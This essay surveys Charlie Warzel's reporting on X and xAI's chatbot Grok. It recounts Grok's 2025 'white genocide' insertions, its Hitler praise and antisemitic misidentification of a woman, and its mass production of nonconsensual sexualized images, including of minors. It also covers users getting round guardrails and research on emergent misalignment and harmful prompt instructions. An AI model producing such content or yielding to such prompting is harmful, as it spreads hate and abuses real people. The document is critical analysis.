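# Charlie Warzel on Elon Musk, Grok and private power over AI

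## Charlie Warzel, Elon Musk's X and the origins of Grok

Charlie Warzel is an American journalist who writes about technology and online extremism for *The Atlantic*. Since 2025 he has argued, using the chatbot Grok as his example, that a few very rich owners control powerful AI systems and answer to almost nobody for what those systems do. Grok comes from xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. Grok is built into X, the social network Musk bought in October 2022, when it was still called Twitter.

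Warzel argues that X is not neutral, that Grok's answers reflect its owner's choices, that Musk escapes consequences when Grok does harm, and that every privately owned chatbot carries the same danger. He was already making the first claim before Grok existed, based on years of reporting on X.

Warzel covered digital media at the trade magazine *Adweek*, then wrote about disinformation and the largest social networks at BuzzFeed News. The New York Times then hired him as a writer at large for its Opinion section. He was the lead writer of the paper's Privacy Project and a finalist for the 2020 Livingston Award for an investigation of smartphone location tracking, according to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Charlie Warzel*. He began contributing to The Atlantic in November 2021 and joined its staff a year later, according to Roush's *The Atlantic hires Warzel to cover tech*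 (2022). He writes the magazine's newsletter Galaxy Brain, and since November 2025 he has also hosted a weekly video podcast, The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain* (2025).

### Twitter before Musk

Warzel's early work on Twitter examined the company's failures without attributing them to anyone's political agenda. In August 2016 he published "A Honeypot for Assholes", a BuzzFeed News investigation into why Twitter had failed for ten years to stop harassment. Ten high-level former employees said the company had never decided what it was. Some people there saw Twitter as a phone line, which carries whatever its customers say, and others saw it as a broadcaster with standards to keep. Several of its early leaders had brought a strong commitment to free speech from Google's blogging service, and the praise Twitter won during the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 strengthened that commitment.

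The product made things worse because any stranger could reply to anyone, and the recipient could not moderate the replies. Former staff told Warzel that managers often dropped changes that might slow user growth, and that seven people had led the product team since 2010. About five years earlier, someone had suggested an easy change, showing replies from people the author follows ahead of replies from strangers, but it was not adopted.

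That October he discussed the problem on NPR, in *The Twitter Paradox* (2016). He cited a BuzzFeed survey of about 2,700 users, which he called unscientific. About 46 percent of respondents said that the last time they reported an abusive post, Twitter took no action that they knew of. Twitter deleted the post or the account in only 56 cases. The company's secrecy seems to have bothered him as much as the numbers. Twitter disclosed so little about its filters that an outsider could hardly tell whether it was seriously trying.

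### From neglect to purpose

After Musk took over, Warzel stopped attributing the network's problems to neglect. His Atlantic essay "Twitter Is a Far-Right Social Network" appeared in May 2023, shortly before Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was due to launch his presidential campaign in a live Twitter event with Musk. Warzel cited the planned event, the right-wing broadcasters who were bringing their shows to Twitter, and the banned accounts Musk had reinstated. He concluded that Twitter now served the same purpose as Parler and Truth Social, smaller networks that catered to the American right, and added that such networks tend to be bad businesses.

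The technology blogger John Gruber (2023) quoted the essay but thought its headline went slightly too far. He wrote that "Far-Right-Friendly" would have been fairer, and was already enough to be a problem. Gruber's version is easier to defend, because a network can welcome and even favour extremists while most of its users come for unrelated things such as sports.

By the autumn of 2024, Warzel no longer saw X mainly as a bad business. In "This Is What $44 Billion Buys You", which Political Wire's *Elon Musk didn't just get a social network* (2024) excerpted days before the presidential election, he granted that the purchase had been a financial disaster but argued that Musk had got "a political weapon" for his money. He gave his evidence in an interview for *What Role Might Elon Musk Play in the Post-Election Period?* (Hendrix, 2024). Musk and his political action committee had opened a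 feed on X where users could post rumours of election fraud. It had 13,000 members when Warzel drafted his essay and about 33,000 the next morning. Warzel attributed the increase to Musk, who has the most followed account on the network, promoting the feed overnight.

Warzel had also run a small experiment that September. He opened a new X account, listed only sports and technology as his interests, and followed only the sports channel ESPN. His feed opened with a post by Musk, followed by Donald Trump, Charlie Kirk and other right-wing figures. He said it was almost identical to a feed of pro-Trump influencers he had kept since 2016.

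This is suggestive, but it is one account on one occasion. Warzel told Hendrix that he knew nothing about X's algorithms and was not saying that anyone was manipulating them. He left open whether Musk had skewed the network through his decisions or "just by his presence". Some of the skew may have arisen without meddling. Warzel cited Washington Post reporting that many progressive users had left, which gave Republican politicians more reach and so more reason to post.

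### Judging a platform by its output

Within days he was writing less cautiously. That November, The Atlantic published Warzel's *X Is a White-Supremacist Site* (2024), with a one-line summary that Musk had turned one of Twitter's most glaring problems into a core feature. Warzel applied a general test: "The output of a platform tells you what it is designed to do." He argued that X's output proves the system was engineered to give hateful ideas a voice and reward the people who hold them, and that X, judged by its "main exports", is therefore a white-supremacist website. Musk's own description of X as a home for free speech does not matter under this test.

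The test is useful because anyone can apply it from outside. An owner can easily claim a good purpose, and outsiders mostly can't see the code and meetings behind a feed, as Warzel had found when he reported on the old Twitter. But posts are public, so a reporter can count them, or track who gains an audience, without guessing what Musk privately wants. For example, the Texas Observer's *Revealed*, an investigation of the people behind four neo-Nazi accounts, describes anonymous accounts that regularly promote racial hatred and whose followings have grown substantially under Musk.

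The inference from output to design is weak, and Warzel's own reporting contains a counterexample. In 2016 a former senior employee told BuzzFeed News that an alien looking at Twitter would conclude that "they must have built this for trolls". Twitter was not built for trolls, and the abuse followed from the free-speech idealism, staff turnover and fixation on growth that the ten former employees described. Applied to Twitter, the test would have led to the alien's mistaken conclusion, because it cannot distinguish an owner who wants the hatred from one who does not bother to stop it.

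Distinguishing neglect from intent requires evidence about decisions, and some exists for X. Musk announced the return of tens of thousands of suspended accounts, cut back the moderation meant to limit hate speech, and has at times replied to extremist accounts. These actions make plain neglect a poor explanation for X after 2022 and support the view that Musk chose a policy with foreseeable results and kept it after those results appeared. The output alone does not establish the stronger claim that X was "engineered" to spread white supremacy.

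Warzel still draws on the older explanation. In March 2026 he devoted an episode of The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain* to Twitter's twentieth anniversary, with the early Twitter executive Jason Goldman as his guest. They discussed the company's free-speech decisions and its underinvestment in safety before turning to Musk. In this account, Musk took over a platform already built to capture attention and used it in a more openly political way. That seems closer to the evidence than the idea that he built something new.

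### How Grok came about

Warzel applied the same reasoning to Grok in *What Are People Still Doing on X?*, an Atlantic essay he wrote after the chatbot posted about "white genocide" in May 2025. By then Grok had been out for a year and a half.

Musk co-founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced large language models, the programs behind such chatbots. Four months later he announced xAI, which would build a large language model. When a user on X raised the contradiction, Musk replied that he had known the letter was futile and had only wanted to be on record, as Pringle reported in *Meet Grok* (2023).

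Musk said he wanted xAI to build a "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking" model. Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* reports his reasoning that an AI interested in humanity will be inclined to help it survive. He also offered the model as an alternative to existing chatbots, which he considered "woke", by which he meant that their makers had trained them to put progressive orthodoxy ahead of the truth.

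xAI announced Grok on 4 November 2023, after about two months of training. The company said that it had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction series, and promised wit, "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. The same announcement, which Pringle quotes, said that AI tools should be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views". Those two promises pull against each other. A chatbot whose owner sells it as the cure for other companies' politics may end up neutral, or it may end up with different politics, and the announcement gave outsiders no way to check which. By Warzel's test, "truth-seeking" is an owner's description of his product and counts for little until there are answers to look at.

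Grok was first available to a small group of testers, and xAI planned to offer it to subscribers to X's most expensive tier, which cost $16 a month. Its selling point over rivals was "real-time knowledge of the world", which it would draw from X. David Meyer, writing in Fortune, doubted that this was an advantage, given how much misinformation X carried.

Grok later became part of ordinary conversation on X. A user can tag its account under someone else's post and ask a question, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. Most chatbots reply to one person privately, and a bad reply becomes public only if that person shares it. When Grok makes a mistake in a thread, xAI has in effect published it. This has made Grok unusually easy to study, but it also means that counting public scandals will tend to overstate how much worse Grok is than chatbots that fail in private.

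### What shapes a chatbot's answers

Much of the later argument over Grok is about whether a particular answer came from the model's training, the system prompt, or text the chatbot looked up while answering.

A large language model first learns from a vast body of text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions more accurate. Companies usually then train the model further on examples of good and bad answers, and this step produces much of a chatbot's tone and many of its refusals. The weights then stay fixed until the company trains the model again. xAI included posts from X in Grok's training material, so the weights can contain habits of speech and belief from X before anyone asks Grok a question.

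The system prompt is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that the company places before each conversation and that users normally do not see. The company might use it to instruct the chatbot to be brief, or to treat news reports with suspicion. The prompt does not change the model's weights. It is the opening of the text that the model continues. An employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the change can reach every user at once.

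To cover events since the end of training, the chatbot's software runs a search when a user asks a question and adds the results to the model's input. For Grok, that input includes current posts on X, so posts on X can shape its answers through both training and search.

Suppose somebody tags Grok under a post claiming that murders in a city have doubled and asks whether that is true. The model receives the system prompt, the post, the question and any search results as one long text, and its weights determine which words are likely to follow. If most of the posts in the search results repeat the claim, Grok may repeat it too. An instruction to distrust the press could have the same effect, as could training on thousands of similar posts, even without a search.

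A reader of the thread would see the same false answer whatever the cause, but the remedy and the blame would differ. If an instruction caused it, someone at xAI wrote that instruction and can quickly delete it. If the fault is in the model's weights, it can persist despite new instructions and may take further training to remove. If the answer came from retrieved posts, strangers wrote the offending words, although xAI chose to let its chatbot rely on them.

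The causes also mix in ways the company may not foresee. Warzel told NPR (2025) in July 2025, the week Grok praised Hitler, that AI companies know what they trained a model on and what instructions they gave it, but not how the model interprets those instructions. He called the instruction to be less politically correct "pretty anodyne", since nobody had told Grok to be antisemitic. In the same interview he described Grok as "sort of a reflection of Elon Musk's values". Both can be true, but the less predictably Grok interprets its instructions, the less any single answer can reveal about what Musk wanted.

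## What Grok's racist and antisemitic posts of 2025 show

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of an organised extermination, when people on X tagged it with unrelated questions. One user had asked about the salary of the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer, and others about HBO Max's change of name or proposed cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Sometimes Grok answered the question first. When a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

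The answers were oddly hedged. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reprints one reply about a pitcher's pay that called the claim "highly debated" and cited the protest song "Kill the Boer". The reply added that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined". Whatever had changed in Grok controlled the subject of its answers better than their conclusion.

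The posts stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policy. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

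xAI did not name the person who made the change. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, pointed out that this was the second time a lone employee had supposedly altered Grok's prompt, after a similar explanation in February. Platformer noted that Musk often posted claims about the persecution of white South Africans himself, and did so again the day after the incident. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify anyone.

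Grok also posted in mid-May that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". A later post from Grok's account attributed this to a "programming error". A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, since the model generates it in the same way as any other answer and may invent it.

### Warzel's argument that X is not neutral

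Warzel published *What Are People Still Doing on X?* in The Atlantic the following week. He meant his argument to hold "even without knowing the precise technical reason" for the posts. Grok had fixated on a white-supremacist talking point, he argued, either because it had picked up an attitude endemic to X through the site's design and users or because somebody was manipulating X to push a viewpoint. X would not be neutral in either case, but Warzel went further and wrote, "Either way, X is racist." He left open only whether the people in charge considered this a feature or a bug.

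The argument is clever because xAI cannot block it by staying silent, but there are more than two possibilities. Language models learn from much besides X, including the books and academic papers that Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* mentions, so a chatbot could pick up a racist myth from the wider web and repeat it on a neutral platform. Instructions can also have unintended effects. Someone who wanted Grok to handle questions about South Africa in a certain way might write an instruction that the model also applies to questions about baseball.

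In the May case, Warzel's second option, deliberate steering, is roughly what happened. A bias endemic to X would not appear before dawn on a Wednesday and vanish the same day, and xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. Informed Comment (2025) gives an example of text that researchers put in front of users' questions, telling Grok to treat the genocide claims as true and cite "Kill the Boer". With such an instruction in place, Grok inserted the same propaganda into unrelated answers.

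But the unknown employee changed Grok's prompt, and nobody has shown that the same person changed X's feed or its rules. The distinction is small, since xAI was X's parent company and Grok answers people inside X's conversations, but it affects how to judge the episode. If one employee broke the rules overnight, the episode shows that xAI guarded its prompt badly. It is evidence of the platform's politics only if that employee was acting on Musk's wishes, and xAI withheld the name that might have settled this. Platformer reports that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues before the incident, which one would not expect from a chatbot under steady political control.

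"Neutral" can also describe either X's rules or its content. If X treated every post alike but most of its active users were racists, its rules would be neutral but its content would not be. Warzel's first option covers both the users and the site's architecture, and X created only the architecture. That option might justify saying that X isn't neutral in its effects, but calling X racist needs more support.

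Warzel has better evidence against X than Grok's posts. Earlier that May, the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, released a song called "Heil Hitler" on X. Other major streaming services and social networks banned it, but on X it got tens of millions of views. After Warzel clicked on a few posts about the song, his feed began to show him remixes, covers and memes of it, then a video of a couple singing it with Nazi salutes, and then a link to a crowdfunding appeal for the same couple, with a goal of $88,000. (Neo-Nazis use 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler".) This is again one man's feed, but X chose to host the song, and recommending more of what users click on is its core business. One altered prompt isn't enough to condemn a whole platform, and Warzel's case would be much the same without the Grok incident.

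### His case for leaving

The essay's title is a question to people who still use X. Warzel retells an anecdote that went viral on Twitter in 2020, about a bartender who threw out a quiet, polite customer for wearing Nazi paraphernalia. The bartender reasoned that such a man becomes a regular and brings friends, and eventually you are running a Nazi bar. Warzel thinks the comparison is apt but incomplete, because algorithms show each user different posts. He compares people who come to X for sports to customers at an outside table, who might hear the occasional slur through the window. He says he doesn't want to judge them.

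Warzel is fairly sympathetic to the other reasons for staying on X. Some people were there first and don't want to surrender the place. Others have spent years building a following and see it as an asset they would have to give up. People also dislike the alternatives. They find Threads lifeless and object that it belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, and they find Mastodon confusing and Bluesky humourless. Warzel answers that nobody would put up with this in the physical world. If a billionaire bought your local bar, humiliated the staff and readmitted everyone who had been banned for harassing the regulars, you would drink elsewhere. He admits that calls to leave sound like purity politics and that using X doesn't make anyone a Nazi, "but also, what exactly are you doing there?"

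The argument is strongest against institutions. Politicians, news outlets and big brands post on X for free, and Warzel says they lend it credibility that only makes its extremists look more normal. A person with few followers lends it hardly any. When individuals leave, there is also a downside that Warzel doesn't discuss in the essay. The year before, he had cited reporting that the departure of progressive users gave Republican politicians more reach on X. If the people who object to racism leave, the remaining posts will be more racist on average, and Grok searches those posts.

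### The Hitler posts of July 2025

Musk repeatedly complained about Grok's answers in June. When Grok answered, correctly, that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements that xAI would use to train Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

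On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend the company added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that had good evidence behind them.

The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had described children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok claimed to recognise the account's owner in a screenshot from a video, called her a "radical leftist" and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what the phrase, an antisemitic meme, meant, Grok replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and repeated a series of stereotypes. Grok had also misidentified the woman. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling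 itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what seems to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, and the woman in it had no apparent connection to the account.

Another user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and in a follow-up it described rounding people up and putting them in camps. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, and later described this as "pure satire". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Within an hour, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of Congress sent to Musk two weeks later.

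By that afternoon Grok had stopped posting text in public. It answered only with images for a while, then stopped that too. In the evening its official account announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts it. The next day Musk said the posts happened because Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

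On 12 July xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed a coding update, which it said it had removed. In a technical account reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI described experiments on Grok's instructions, including ablations, in which engineers remove one part at a time to see whether the bad behaviour stops. xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions: to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending people who are politically correct; to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response; and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

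This mechanism is plausible, because a model told to match the tone of a thread that contains slurs will tend to use slurs in its reply. That reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next one has more slurs to match. xAI said the instructions had caused Grok to follow earlier posts, however unsavoury, rather than refuse.

However, outsiders could not check the account against the public record. xAI had promised two months earlier to publish Grok's prompts, but Willison noticed that the published history did not include the line about offending the politically correct.

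That file did contain the other possible cause, the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims that most reporters blamed. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that xAI deleted the instruction on 9 July and added a close variant on 12 July, the day of the apology. The original wording is also in the system prompt of Grok 4, which xAI released that week, as reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025). It appears there near a new instruction to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok that a search brings up. Evidently xAI either didn't believe that the "politically incorrect" instruction had caused the trouble or didn't mind the risk.

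### Could xAI have seen it coming?

On 8 July, The Atlantic published "Elon Musk's Grok Is Calling for a New Holocaust", by Warzel and his colleague Matteo Wong. Four days later Warzel discussed the posts on NPR. The host, Scott Detrow, read out a sentence from Warzel's latest article, in which Warzel stressed that the world's richest man, until recently a member of the Trump administration, owned and ran the platform. In the interview, Warzel said that AI companies cannot tell how a model will interpret its instructions and that Grok reflects Musk's values.

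Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that week that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". He still wasn't surprised by the toxic posts, because such models first learn from unfiltered online text. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, thought the outcome was almost inevitable. "You turn the dial for politically incorrect," he told Czopek, and a flood of politically incorrect posts follows.

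Research on "emergent misalignment" seems at first to support Warzel. When developers train a finished model a little further on narrow, harmful material, it can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident after training models to write insecure code. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad advice in several fields, and could completely undo the damage from insecure code with 200 harmless training examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour can misbehave in very different ways.

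All of that concerns training, whereas xAI blamed instructions. The two seem to corrupt a model in different ways, judging by the results in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Before any harmful training, the researchers measured how close a large set of ordinary user questions lay to the harmful material in the model's internal representations. After the training, the models gave more evil answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and data. The researchers also took models without the harmful training and told them in the system prompt to be evil. These models' answers were worse on average than those of the harmfully trained models, but distance predicted almost nothing about how evil each answer was.

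The same result is a problem for Warzel's claim about prediction, because Li and colleagues could predict, at least roughly, where a model would go wrong. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which xAI has for Grok but outsiders don't.

Research on prompts offers a closer parallel to xAI's account. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested several leading models that almost always chose safe actions. When the earlier behaviour they were shown was harmful, adding one instruction to stay consistent with it made them choose harmful actions nearly every time. That looks a lot like telling Grok to match the tone of a thread full of neo-Nazis. But xAI never disclosed everything that went into the July update, and Musk had been talking about retraining Grok on rewritten data, so a change in the model's weights can't be ruled out.

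Warzel is right that a short, mild-looking instruction can have effects its author didn't foresee, but testing can reveal them. xAI identified the three lines within four days by running experiments that it could have run before the update went live. It also had a recent warning, because in May a single change to the prompt had dominated Grok's answers for hours.

### Musk's values and the question of blame

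Detrow asked Warzel whether the posts were more an indictment of the people in charge of X or of the people talking on it. Warzel said they were an indictment of the level of discourse on X "more than anything", and he attributed that discourse to Musk's reinstatement of banned accounts and tolerance of hate speech. He described Grok as having taken in the whole site and produced a snapshot of it. Beacken and Becker (2025) make a similar case in *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X*, but they also write that the antisemitic material in Grok's training data circulates widely online, "including on X", so it is unclear how much of it came from X.

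The Atlantic had made the point about values more bluntly that week, arguing that Musk and xAI's researchers had communicated their values to Grok, and that its turning into a neo-Nazi in response "speaks volumes". Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, objected that a company can give a model one set of values and get the opposite result. In *X lost its CEO, but it hasn’t lost Musk* (2025), he gave the example of Google, which wanted its Gemini model to show more diversity in pictures of people such as doctors, but the model depicted Second World War Nazis as Black.

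The objection works against the strong version of the claim, that the posts reveal what Musk believes. Nobody concluded from Gemini's pictures that Google admired the Nazis, and Grok's praise of Hitler doesn't prove that Musk does. But Gemini did what Google had asked, only far too much and in the wrong places, so the example isn't really one of opposite values. Grok's posts look like the same kind of overshoot, in the direction Musk had been asking for since June. Warzel also calls Grok's behaviour unpredictable. That is consistent with "a reflection of Elon Musk's values" if the phrase means that Musk chose the direction, but not if it means that the content of the posts reveals what he believes.

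The two claims also lead to different kinds of blame. If xAI lost control of Grok, it was at fault for releasing a badly tested change to a chatbot that posts in public, a mistake that any AI company could make and that better testing would fix. If Grok went wrong because of what its owner wanted, testing won't help much, since the owner decides which results count as failures. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the posts that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes to Grok's instructions, but he had publicly asked for the politically incorrect material and advertised the update as an improvement.

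Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, asked in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. Musk's remark about Grok being too compliant suggests that users were mainly responsible, but xAI's own technical account suggests that the company was, because the prodding worked so well only after xAI had told Grok to reflect the tone of whoever was talking to it.

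## Whether Musk has escaped consequences for Grok

On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and videos, according to Pfefferkorn's *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). By the end of the month, X users were using it to produce sexualized images of real women and children without their consent, and Grok was posting the results in public. Max Read puts the rate at roughly 160,000 images a day in *Why won't someone do something about Elon Musk?* The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a higher rate, with Grok posting about 3 million sexualized images on X in little more than a week, some 23,000 of them showing children, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

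The Nation (2026) reported in mid-January that victims had no way of getting X to delete images that its own chatbot had made. One victim was Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. Read notes that even she could not get a prompt response about a Grok-altered picture that showed her as a minor.

### The crisis of impunity

Warzel responded with an Atlantic article, "Elon Musk Cannot Get Away With This", and explained its argument on television on 21 January, in PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026). He says the scandal is part of a "crisis of impunity", in which powerful people expect no consequences for what they do. He connects this crisis to Donald Trump's second term and thinks Trump sets the standard for how executives, politicians and institutions behave. He says scandals are now so frequent that anyone who waits, refuses to apologise and carries on can rely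 on the next one to draw attention away from the last.

His example was Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who co-sponsored the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law on nonconsensual sexual imagery. Cruz at first called the Grok images unacceptable. Soon afterwards he posted a photograph of himself with his arm around Musk. The photograph is weak evidence about law enforcement, which isn't a senator's job, but it suggests that the scandal had done little harm to Musk's standing with his political allies. In the same weeks the Pentagon announced that it would bring Grok onto its networks.

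Apps that sexualize photographs, and trolls who use them, existed before Grok could do it. Warzel was concerned about their combination on X, which he compared to connecting 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for cruelty, to a network where politicians, celebrities and brands post. Someone using an obscure app has to find it, make the picture and then look for an audience, whereas on X the request, the picture and the audience could all be in one thread. Federica Fedorczyk, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, also singles out Grok's ability to immediately publish what it makes. Warzel said this had turned sexual abuse into a meme and a game, and his colleague Matteo Wong (2026), in *Elon Musk's Pornography Machine*, likewise described harassment on X as the latest meme.

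Warzel called this "unprecedented", which goes too far if he means the abuse itself. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) places it in a years-long history of abuse on the platform, and Warzel himself reported on Twitter's harassment problem in 2016. It was new, however, for the company to supply the tool and for its chatbot's account to publish the output.

Warzel wants a firm social limit on AI-generated sexual images of children, which hardly anybody defends. He expects that if the owner of a popular network can let his product make them and carry on as before, nobody will hold AI companies to a standard on more disputed harms. This is a persuasive reason to begin enforcement with these images, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a case can stall for legal reasons that have little to do with how strongly people feel about it.

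### Musk's defence

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and put the number at "literally zero". He said Grok refuses illegal requests, and that when "adversarial hacking" makes it do something unexpected, the company fixes the bug immediately. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account had already warned of consequences for people who used Grok to make illegal content.

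Warzel replied that an owner cannot treat what Grok produces under attack as separate from the rest of its output, because people attack every widely used technology. He thinks a company that releases a product to millions of people needs a staff that keeps up with the attackers.

Musk has good reason to hold users responsible. They asked for the images, and Warzel had watched groups on other forums share ways around Grok's guardrails. No company will stop all of them. But "hacking" is a poor description of the first days of the scandal, when Grok was complying with what Fedorczyk calls "simple user requests" thousands of times an hour. Musk's denial also covers only naked images of minors, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted sexualized ones, so it could be true without answering most of the complaint.

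xAI doesn't seem to have paid the basic cost Warzel describes, either. For most of 2025 Grok's safety team supposedly consisted of two or three people, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She sets that against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year.

### The free-speech dispute

Trump and Musk both presented action against X as an attack on free speech. In Britain, Kemi Badenoch and Nigel Farage, who lead the Conservatives and Reform UK, opposed a temporary ban on the network. Ball, in *Elon Musk’s green light for paedophilia*, thought they had badly misread their voters, since the British public opposes making such images by more than 20 to 1. But people can detest the images and still not want the government to block a whole network.

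Warzel described a feeling on X that abuse simply comes with free speech, and linked it to Musk's long-professed free-speech maximalism. He called this wrong, because leaving harassment unchecked also restricts the speech of the people it targets. When women objected to what Grok was doing, he said, an "army of trolls" used the feature against them to bully them off X.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing does no harm, but it is little help in deciding how much to remove. Plenty of lawful argument also drives people off social networks, and a regulator who treated every such effect as grounds for removal could take down a great deal of it. Warzel's case is much stronger for these images, because X could restrict one feature without deleting anybody's opinions. The free-speech objection has most force against proposals like the one in Disconnect's *Elon Musk’s X must be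 banned*, which would silence millions of people who never used Grok. On PBS, Warzel asked for consequences for the people who ran the company, not for a ban.

### What X changed

Warzel says X restricted Grok in three steps over about two weeks. It first stopped users from getting images by tagging Grok in public, which he called "one small layer of friction". Then it made image generation a paid feature, which disturbed him because X was in effect selling the abuse. After three or four more days of pressure, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block covered paying users too, and X said it would add location-based blocks where the law forbids such content.

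The last step came at about the time governments began to act. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by 12 January. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, opened a formal investigation that day and had welcomed X's new measures by 15 January (Ofcom, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that regulators caused the change, since advertisers, journalists and users were also complaining. But X would have had little reason to make the change if it had expected no consequences at all.

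Warzel gave X credit for having "fixed plenty" and said he could no longer find the abuse in its earlier form. Later findings were worse for the company. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Producing sexualized images does not seem to have required hacking either, since Reuters found that Grok would still sexualize pictures of people even when the user said they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

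### Penalties and open cases

Warzel's fear that the next scandal would bury this one has not come true. Two American states sued over the images in late November 2026, and the British and European investigations were still open that autumn. But much less has happened by the standard he set on PBS. He said that AI-generated abuse would keep growing unless people lost their jobs or companies faced "significant repercussions", and that he did not mean "slap on the wrist fines".

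Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within weeks, which was a real sanction. Warzel pointed out that people can get around the blocks with a VPN, software that hides a user's location.

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an inquiry in January, then ordered xAI by letter to stop. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. More than 30 other attorneys general wrote to xAI that month, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026). They wanted it to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. The signatories included officials from Idaho, Oklahoma and Utah as well as New York, so Musk's closeness to a Republican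 president did not protect him from officials in Republican states.

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI, which SpaceX has renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. The Record quotes Virginia's lawyers as saying that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The lawyers allege that Musk led a decision to win users with sexual content and that the company removed standard safeguards to do it.

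SpaceX answered that the users had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get past its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). Musk made the same defence in January, and it would be much weaker if Virginia proved its account of the decision. Both states want civil penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders against the practices. Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*), so the total would depend on what the court counts as a violation.

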